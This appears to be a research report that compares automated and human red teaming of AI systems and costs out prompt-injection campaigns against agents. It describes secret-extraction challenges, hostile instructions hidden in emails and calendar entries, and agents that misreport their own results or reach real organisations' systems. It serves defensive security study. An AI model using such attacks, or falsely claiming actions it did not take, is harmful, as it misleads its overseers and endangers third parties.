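The largest body of data comes from Crucible, a website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges over 400 days. In a typical challenge, the user had to get a secret out of a chatbot. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

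The unit in these rates is one user paired with one challenge, and only 347 of these pairs involved automation. The paper describes this share as 5.2% of users in one place and 5.2% of attacks in another, but the numbers fit 5.2% of pairs.

Users chose their own methods, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. People who write scripts to attack a chatbot are likely to have more technical skill than the average visitor and to care more about solving the challenge. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so its users weren't simply picking easy ones. But many of those rates come from very few people. On one challenge, the automated rate of 50% appears to represent one success by two users.

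The researchers also counted mixed efforts as automated. If a user ran a script without success and then solved the challenge by hand, they credited the success to automation. This doesn't explain the gap, because the 160 purely automated efforts had a higher success rate (76.9%) than the 187 mixed ones (63.1%).

A more serious problem is that sessions were classed as automated partly because they had many requests. The researchers first labelled a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They trained a classifier on these labels, and its strongest signal was the number of requests. They then used language models to judge the sessions that the classifier flagged as likely to be automated. A user who gave up after five messages would therefore usually count as a manual failure, while one who kept going was more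 likely to count as automated.

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones averaged eight. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed about 8% of the time and a session of 472 would succeed about 99% of the time. The difference in success could therefore come largely from the number of attempts. The ability to keep trying is still a real advantage of software. In one automated session, a chatbot connected to a database refused 613 requests, more than most people would have typed, before revealing the secret on the 614th.

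When manual solvers succeeded, they were often faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated solvers. Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, but those medians give a ratio of 7.7. They also report a typical manual time for a challenge that their own table shows nobody solved by hand. The speed gap is partly a result of selection, as they acknowledge, because people are unlikely to write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

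The main limitation of Crucible's data for the question of replacement is that they compare people who have scripts with people who don't. Even in the automated group, a person signed up for the challenge, decided to use a script and set it running. The data give a company a good reason to equip its testers with automation, but they don't show that the company can do without the testers. Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, also has a commercial interest, since it makes the testing agent that Dheekonda and colleagues describe.

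### AIRTBench and the 5,000-fold speed advantage

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), another Dreadnode study, removed people from the automated side of the comparison. It gave 12 language models 70 of Crucible's challenges, with the same descriptions and starting code that people receive. People and models therefore face the same targets, and the website checks their answers in the same way. Most models had ten runs of up to 100 steps at each challenge.

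The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. No model solved the "extractor2" challenge, which 99 people had solved. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

Dawson and colleagues also claim that models were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on hard challenges. On one called "turtle", human solvers took an average of 1,296.5 hours and Claude took 8.9 minutes, a ratio of about 8,700. But the human average is equal to 54 days, and it is hard to believe that anyone worked nonstop for that long. The Crucible study measured the time from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including breaks, so someone who tried a challenge once and solved it two months later would be recorded as taking two months. AIRTBench appears to use the same measure.

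Claude's 8.9 minutes, on the other hand, is the running time of the only one of its ten runs that solved "turtle", and it leaves out the other nine. The speed claim therefore compares a program's working time on its successful run with a person's calendar time. The medians in the Crucible study aren't consistent with each other, but they are all under half an hour for a successful effort. Models may well be faster than people at these puzzles, though almost certainly not by a factor of thousands.

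### Ten professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a professional engagement. The target was a large university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines in daily use. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them for at least ten hours of work. They also tested their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate component checks each finding before submission.

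People and agents used the same type of computer and submitted findings to the same judges. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only its first ten hours counted. The researchers scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and severity.

| | Findings submitted | Valid | Overall rank | Model fees per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked professional | 13 | 13 | 1st | None |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 2nd | $59 |
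| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 7th | $18 |

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional. The $60 is an average US salary divided by working hours, so a client would normally pay a testing firm more. The $18 an hour that appears near the second-place result in the paper's summary is for a different version. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only model usage fees. They leave out the cost of the researcher who watched every run, ready to stop it, and the university employee who monitored the network.

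ARTEMIS produced more false alarms than most of the professionals. Two of the better version's 11 findings were invalid, as were five of the cheaper version's, while eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password because the server had returned "200 OK". The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at a browser would have seen at once.

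Working without a browser also explains why ARTEMIS missed the most important flaw that it failed to find. Eight professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access web page. ARTEMIS had trouble with the graphical interface, reported some minor configuration errors on the same page and moved on. On an older server, not using a browser was an advantage. Modern browsers would not load the server's outdated web page, so the professionals gave up, while both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and exploited the server's flaw.

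Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. With enough help, it found all four. This suggests that it could carry out the attacks but had trouble identifying where to look, which is a good reason to pair such an agent with an experienced tester.

The better version of ARTEMIS came second partly because of the scoring. By number of valid findings, it would have come third, behind two people with 13 each. The professionals found 49 distinct flaws between them, but comparing that total with ARTEMIS's nine would again compare a group with a single run. Two of the flaws appeared in most participants' reports, but most of the others appeared in only one or two, so a university that had hired only one of these professionals would have missed most of what the group found.

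Each version of ARTEMIS had only one counted run, so its rank could change on a second try. The comparison covered ten hours, while a penetration test usually takes one or two weeks. A longer test might have favoured people, because the best professionals tended to use one success to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to submit its finding and move on. The university's staff knew about the test and let through some actions they would normally have blocked. Even so, this is the strongest evidence that an AI agent can do a professional's work in an ordinary penetration test, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used.

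### The review of 111 studies

Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports that researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. They found that agents can handle separate stages of a penetration test but often lose track of information between them. For example, an agent may try a password on the wrong machine or rely on a network route that no longer exists. It may also accept plausible output as proof that an action worked, as ARTEMIS did with the login page.

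In one benchmark cited in the review, agents completed the whole sequence of stages 31% of the time. Without a human success rate for the same tasks, this doesn't show that people would do better. Results vary widely between systems. A research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory networks, while the strongest alternative did so in three.

Lin and colleagues also ran Incalmo on the university network, where it stalled while mapping the machines and found nothing. They blame its rigid sequence of tasks. The model and set-up may have differed from those in the laboratory, but a company should still be wary of any tool whose success rate comes only from test networks.

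### Which results apply to agents as targets

The university study and most of the work in the review concern conventional systems, such as servers and networks, so they don't show how well software can find flaws in an AI agent's behaviour.

They are still relevant to the conventional parts of an agent deployment. The example assistant's unchecked command is an ordinary bug, and once an attacker can run commands on the server, the rest of the attack resembles what ARTEMIS did at the university. A program like ARTEMIS could plausibly confirm the bug, look for stored passwords and try them on nearby machines. It would be less likely to identify the ignored access level as a flaw unless somebody had given it the company's rules.

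The weaknesses described in the review probably also affect automated testing of AI agents. To get from the supplier's email to the server, a tester has to remember which message worked and what access it gave. To find the poisoned calendar entry, a tester has to connect a note from one session with a leak in another. An attacking agent that loses track between stages could miss both. False alarms may be even more common when the target is itself a language model, since it can claim to have sent an email it never sent.

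The prices and the trouble with browsers are less likely to apply, because fees depend on the model and how much text it processes, and models have become better at operating a screen.

The injection studies used agents as targets, but the organisers had already chosen the attacker's goal and where the hostile text would go. For the example assistant, this would mean telling both sides to hide an instruction in a supplier's email and get internal details sent out. The studies would then measure how well each side writes the email, but not which side would have thought of attacking through supplier visits, which is much of what a company pays a tester to do. At the university, people and programs had to decide what to attack, but the network wasn't an AI agent. None of the head-to-head studies asked both sides to find unknown flaws in a complete, deployed agent.

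A company could run a small version of that experiment with the example assistant. It would give two testers and an automated attacker separate copies, with the same logins, source code and notes on how employees arrange visits. Both sides would have the same budget, including the wages of whoever sets up the software. A third party who didn't know either side's methods would then confirm the findings and count the distinct flaws. One trial wouldn't settle much, since a four-to-three result could depend on a single lucky email. The company would need several teams, several runs of the software and preferably more than one agent.

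### The studies side by side

| Study | Target | Budget | Result | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 29 simulated agent scenarios | Search: one run of up to 800 queries per scenario. People: up to several hundred per scenario, with uneven effort | Search 69%, best individual 75%, all entrants together 100% | Sets a crowd against a single run |
| Wallace and colleagues | Simulated agents running GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red could test drafts on the target. Human attacks were fixed | GPT-Red succeeded more often than people | Compares new attacks with stored ones |
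| Mulla and colleagues | 30 challenges, mostly chat puzzles | Unequal: an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and eight per manual one | 69.5% solved with automation, 47.6% by hand | Users chose their method, and heavy use helped define automation |
| Dawson and colleagues | 70 AI security puzzles | Models: usually ten runs of up to 100 steps. People: no common limit | Best model solved 43 of 70 | Speed claim compares running time with calendar time |
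| Lin and colleagues | University network of about 8,000 machines | About ten hours each | ARTEMIS versions came 2nd and 7th, with nine and six valid findings. Professionals had three to 13 each | One counted run per version, scored by the developers of ARTEMIS |
| Markovic, on the review of 111 studies | Mostly conventional systems | Varied | Agents completed all stages 31% of the time in one benchmark | Gives no human rate for the same tasks |

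## What each kind of test costs, in tokens and in working time

At the university, the better version of ARTEMIS cost almost as much per hour as a professional, even before counting the researcher who watched it run. Published prices for automated tests often have this gap. They cover tokens but not the hours people spend setting up a test and checking its results. A full budget includes both:

total cost = S × Q × (T × p_T + A × p_A + J × p_J) + H × w

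S is the number of scenarios and Q the number of queries per scenario. T, A and J are the tokens that the target, attacker and judge use in one query, and each p is the price of those tokens. H is the hours of setup, supervision and triage, and w is the hourly wage. *OTora* (2026), which tests agents against attacks that slow them down with needless reasoning, gives a more detailed version that prices input and output tokens separately for every call and adds the costs of computing time and running tools.

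Garak's stock prompts need no attacker model, so A is zero. Scoring the responses with a keyword rule makes J zero too. The cost of a human engagement is almost entirely H × w.

### Why agents cost more than chatbots

A chatbot usually answers an attack in one model call. An agent may need a dozen, and each call resends everything that came before. If the instructions, tool descriptions and user's request take F tokens, and each step adds d tokens of tool calls and results, then a run of n calls reads:

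input tokens = n × F + d × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose F is 4,000, d is 600, and the model writes 100 tokens per call. A run of four calls then reads 19,600 tokens and writes 400, for a total of 20,000. A run of eight calls uses 49,600, about two and a half times as many. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, found the same pattern in practice. Raising an agent's limit from 15 messages to 30 or 50 often made token use grow faster than the limit.

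The fixed part can also be large. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, its browser tool definitions add about 6,600 tokens to a request, and its computer-use tool definitions add about 4,500. Screenshots use additional tokens.

Many agents use far more than 20,000 tokens per run. *DecisionBench* (2026), which studies how agents delegate work, reports usage for 11 models. That usage comes to about 26 calls and 220,000 tokens per task, excluding retries, and 93% of the tokens were input.

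### Token prices in autumn 2026

These are OpenAI's and Anthropic's list prices per million tokens. The last column assumes DecisionBench's mix of 93% input and 7% output tokens, with no caching.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $12.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $5.12 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $2.56 |
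| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $2.56 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.13 |

The cheapest models cost a hundredth as much as the most expensive. Prices also change quickly. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), a vendor's summary of Google's price list, lists Gemini 4 Argon at $2 for input and $10 for output through November, and twice that from 1 December. Long prompts can also cost more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that requests with more than 272,000 input tokens are charged twice the usual price for input and one and a half times the usual price for output.

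The examples below assume a blended price of $4 per million tokens, which is too low for Astra and too high for many other agents. In DecisionBench, the price was about $1.71 per million, including cached tokens.

### A budget for an adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on 80 scenarios, with up to 800 queries per scenario. If every scenario used all 800 queries at 20,000 tokens each, the target agent would use 1.28 billion tokens. That would cost $5,120 at $4 per million tokens, or 8 cents per query.

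The same campaign would cost about $16,400 with Astra as the target and about $160 with Luna. If each query took as many tokens as a DecisionBench task, the campaign would cost about $56,000 even at $4 per million tokens. A company should therefore measure its agent's token use over a few dozen runs before setting a budget.

The simplest way to save money is to stop each search sooner. A limit of 100 queries per scenario cuts the cost to $640. Nasr and colleagues found that most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so the limit often loses little, but it can miss a weakness. Against GPT-5 Mini with the MELON defence, the median successful search needed 110 queries, so a limit of 100 would have missed more than half the scenarios the full search broke.

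Spending in steps avoids part of this problem. Suppose the search first gives each of the 80 scenarios up to 100 queries and drops each one as it breaks. If 50 break after an average of 40 queries and the other 30 survive all 100, this step takes 5,000 queries and costs $400. Giving the 30 survivors up to 700 more queries each costs at most another $1,680. The total is then at most $2,080, about 40% of the full price, and each survivor can still get the full 800 queries. But the search finds only one way into each of the 50 weak scenarios.

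Some runs can also end early. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes predicting a run's outcome from its first part. In an injection test, a program can simply end the run once the forbidden email is in the outbox, unless the tester also wants to know whether the agent finishes the user's task.

Caching saves money without dropping any attacks. A provider stores the beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next call repeats it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, for Opus 5.5, a twentieth of the normal price to read it back. The four-call run described above would cost 8.6 cents on Opus 5.5 without caching and 4.0 cents with it. Attacks on the same scenario share their first 4,000 tokens. If those are already in the cache when a run starts, the cost falls to 2.1 cents. At that rate, 64,000 runs would cost about $1,300, compared with about $5,500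 without caching.

A related method avoids repeating the start of a run. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) branches from chosen points in a conversation, and each branch uses about 3,300 tokens from the agent. An injection tester could do something similar by saving the agent's state just before it opens the hostile email.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer half-price processing for requests that can wait. This works well for judges, which can label all the replies overnight, but less well for agents, because each call depends on the result of the one before. Anthropic excludes its managed agent sessions from the discount for this reason.

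### When a cheap judge is expensive

Judges are a small part of the cost of an agent test because a judge usually reads each run once, while the target rereads its own history at every step. They can be the largest part of the cost of testing a chatbot. *AutoRISE* (2026), an automated search for jailbreaks, spent $115.85 on two campaigns, and judges accounted for 54% to 72% of that because three of them scored every reply.

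A cheaper judge model can cost more overall if it raises more false alarms. In a test of 1,000 runs, a judge that reads 6,000 tokens per run costs about 60 cents at Haiku 5.5's input price and $24 at Opus 5.5's. Suppose that 20 of the attacks succeed, and that the cheaper judge wrongly flags 10% of the failed attacks while the more expensive one flags 5%. The cheaper judge then produces 49 more false alarms. If a person who earns $60 an hour needs five minutes to dismiss each one, the extra alarms cost $245.

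Replacing only some of a scanner's judges with a stronger model can be enough to improve accuracy. Erez and colleagues put the price of a full garak scan at $14.86 in one place and $14.38 in another. Replacing all the unreliable default judges with a language model added $5.25. Replacing only the few where it would help most added 15 cents and raised accuracy from 72% to 82%. Replacing a further group as well raised accuracy to 89%, for a total added cost of $1.66.

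### Adding people to the budget

The next table completes the budget for the 80 scenarios. It assumes that the attacker uses 3,000 tokens per query at $4 per million and that a cheap judge reads 6,000. The $60 hourly wage comes from the university study, and the hours are assumptions.

| Item | 100 queries per scenario | 800 queries per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Target agent | $640 | $5,120 |
| Attacker | $96 | $768 |
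| Judge | $5 | $38 |
| Setup, 24 hours | $1,440 | $1,440 |
| Triage, 10 or 20 hours | $600 | $1,200 |
| Total | $2,781 | $8,566 |

Wages make up almost three quarters of the cost of the shorter campaign, so halving token prices would save only 13%. In the longer campaign, tokens cost more than wages.

The attacker's share can vary a lot. *AutoPI* compares attackers using equal amounts of computing because comparing them at equal numbers of attempts can be misleading. By its developers' own measurements, which include training, one attempt takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time with their attacker and 2.9 to 14.5 seconds with three others. A hundred attempts with the slowest attacker therefore use as much GPU time as about 2,400 with the fastest. According to *Agent Against Agent*, training its attacker cost about $20 in fees, not counting a subscription to the model that wrote the attacks. It estimates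 that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning may need 10,000 queries to the target, which can cost more than $100 with GPT-5.

The $2,000 that each professional received at the university gives a rough market rate for human testers. For at least ten hours of work, that is at most $200 an hour, or $1,600 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, two testers cost $16,000 for a five-day week. A testing firm could well charge more, because it must also pay for management, insurance and time between clients.

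The $16,000 figure for the human week uses a contractor's fee, while the $2,781 figure for the automated campaign uses an employee's salary, so the two are not directly comparable. If everyone is paid $60 an hour, the week costs $4,800 and the campaign $2,781. At $200 an hour, they cost $16,000 and $7,541. The campaign costs roughly half as much at either rate, a much smaller advantage than you would expect from the token prices. The testers also examine the code, the permissions and the ways flaws combine, while the campaign covers only the scenarios somebody wrote for it.

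The software's advantage grows when the company repeats the test. The setup already exists, so another 100-query campaign costs about $1,340. A second week of human testing costs almost as much as the first, unless the testers only recheck old findings.

### Rough prices for the example assistant

The same assumptions give a price for each way of testing the example assistant. The model fees are based on an assumed 8 cents per agent run, except for the code scan, which uses the highest cost reported for AgentFuzz. The hours are also assumptions and include setup and triage.

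| Test | Agent runs | Model fees | Hours | Total at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak's standard probes | 1,800 | $144 | 8 | $624 |
| Promptfoo with a careful description | 200 | $16 | 16 | $976 |
| Code scan with AgentFuzz | Not counted | $7 | 24 | $1,447 |
| 60 custom scenarios, 25 attempts each | 1,500 | $120 | 32 | $2,040 |
| Adaptive attacker, 80 scenarios | 8,000 | $741 | 34 | $2,781 |
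| Two testers for a week | Not counted | None | 80 | $4,800 |

Software licences may add to the cost. According to Agent Security Index, the free edition of Promptfoo allows 10,000 probes a month. Of the six commercial platforms in the index, only Enkrypt AI publishes prices, with paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month. A company testing its agent still has to pay for the agent's tokens, and 10,000 probes at 8 cents each would cost $800.

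### What researchers have spent

The published cost of one run varies widely. Erez and colleagues' garak scan cost less than one cent per prompt because it tested models without tools. *Proteus* (2026), an automated red team for agent skills, cost about $125 for every experiment in the paper. Running DecisionBench's agents cost $8,824, or about 38 cents per task.

The most capable models can cost far more on long tasks. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive simulations from videos, reports an average cost per task of about $14 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 and about $6 for GPT-6 Astra. EarlyEval reports that one pass through a software benchmark can cost more than $2,200 with an expensive model. None of these benchmarks tests security, but an attack on an agent during such a task would cost about as much as the task. At $14 per run, the 8,000-run campaign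 would cost $112,000, and human testers would probably cost less.

Nasr and colleagues note that large groups of human testers are expensive too. The first prize they offered was $8,000, not counting the other prizes or the work of running the contest.

### The cost of a confirmed finding

In the earlier scan, 1,000 attacks produced 116 reported successes, of which 18 were real and came from two flaws. At 8 cents per run, the scan costs $80 in tokens, or 69 cents per reported success. Triage at five minutes per report takes a person almost ten hours and costs $580. The total of $660 comes to $37 per real success and $330 per distinct, confirmed flaw.

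Lin and colleagues' results show how false alarms can change a ranking. The two versions of ARTEMIS cost $590 and $180 in model fees over the ten hours that counted. Suppose someone paid $60 an hour spends an hour checking each submission and, for ARTEMIS, another person watches the whole run.

| | Fee per submission | Fee per valid finding | With checking | With checking and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
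| ARTEMIS with several models | $54 | $66 | $139 | $206 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | $16 | $30 | $140 | $240 |
| Top-ranked professional | $154 | $154 | $214 | $214 |

The GPT-5 version's fee per submission is less than a third of its rival's and just over a tenth of the best professional's. With the cost of checking included, the two versions cost the same, because five of the GPT-5 version's 11 submissions were false alarms. Adding supervision makes the GPT-5 version the most expensive of the three. Most of the other professionals found fewer flaws for the same pay, and one run per version is not enough to settle which option is cheapest. The figures do show that a price that excludes checking can be almost meaningless.

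Code scans look much cheaper per flaw. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 20 agents for at most $138 in model fees, or about $4 each, with no false alarms. Even if people had spent four hours on each agent at $60 an hour, the total cost would have been about $145 per flaw.

Duplicates, like false alarms, increase the work needed to find each vulnerability. AutoPI cites an experiment in which a search that kept reusing successful attacks had a success rate of 45.5% but found only 24 unique vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. If both searches used the same amount of tokens and working time, the one that reused attacks needed more than three times as much of each per unique vulnerability.

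Someone also has to recognise duplicates. *T-MAP* (2026), an automated attacker for agents with tools, reduces this work by counting distinct sequences of tool calls. 300 attack prompts per test environment produced an average of about 24 distinct sequences that carried out an attack. Several of these could still come from one missing permission check, so a person might merge them further.

A person would need about 48 hours to read the 573 "findings" from the three-hour test by Dheekonda and colleagues at Dreadnode, at five minutes per finding. T-MAP's developers paid graduate students $20 to label 24 records of agent behaviour, or 83 cents each. At that rate, labelling the 573 findings would cost under $500, but the students only rated whether an attack had succeeded and didn't look for its cause.

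Cost per finding also doesn't show which flaws a test finds. On the example assistant, the garak scan finds one flaw for $624, and the Promptfoo scan finds two for $488 each. Two testers who find four flaws in a week cost $1,200 per flaw. But if the company paid for the garak scan again, it would only find the known template again. Once the scans are done, the cost of the next new finding is the more useful figure. More scans with the same prompts would not find the disguised step or the chain that ends with commands on the server, however much the company spent on them.

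### Testing again after each change

The model behind an agent can change without any decision by the company that runs the agent. OpenAI's price list, for example, includes model names ending in "latest" that will point to newer models as they come out. If an application uses such a name, its last penetration test may have been run on a model it no longer uses.

If a new flaw is equally likely to appear on any day, it will exist for an average of six months before the next yearly test. If the company releases 24 new versions of its assistant a year, a week of human testing before each release would cost $384,000 a year at $200 an hour. For the security team with 500 applications in Novee's argument, one such week per application would cost $8 million.

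Scanning at each release is affordable. Running the 60 custom scenarios costs $120 in tokens, and two hours of triage at $60 an hour adds another $120, so 24 scans a year cost $5,760. But however often the scan runs, it won't find a flaw that no scenario covers, so finding one still depends on the yearly test.

The company can scan the code whenever a developer edits it and run the custom scenarios before every release and after every change of model. It could run an adaptive attacker four times a year. People would test the assistant once a year, and again whenever it gets a new tool, permission or source of outside text, since nobody has written scenarios for those yet. If in-house staff cost $60 an hour and outside testers work for one week at $200 an hour, the first year would cost about $30,000, not counting code scans or extra human tests. More than half of that would go to the outside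 testers.

### Accidents and runaway bills

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents in misconfigured evaluations had reached the systems of real organisations. The budgets above leave out the cost of such an accident, which can include an investigation, legal advice and repairs to somebody else's system.

A small risk per run becomes serious over thousands of runs. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contacting a real outsider, a campaign of 8,000 runs has a 55% chance of doing so at least once. Two testers who make 200 attempts have a 2% chance, and they may notice a mistake before repeating it. A company that automates its tests should therefore spend some of the setup hours blocking outside connections, replacing real accounts with fake ones, and checking that both work before the first attack.

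Testing can also cost far more than expected. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) studied attacks that make an agent with tools run up charges. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, while no ordinary session cost more than 2.5 cents. A company that budgeted for 8,000 runs based on ordinary use would expect to pay at most $200, but it would owe about $27,000 if every run cost as much as the worst attack. A spending limit helps, but one run in Video2World reached $61.07 despite a $60 limit because the provider reported the charges late. With hundreds of runs in parallel, the same delay could cause a much larger overrun, so the limit should apply to the whole campaign and leave some room for late charges.
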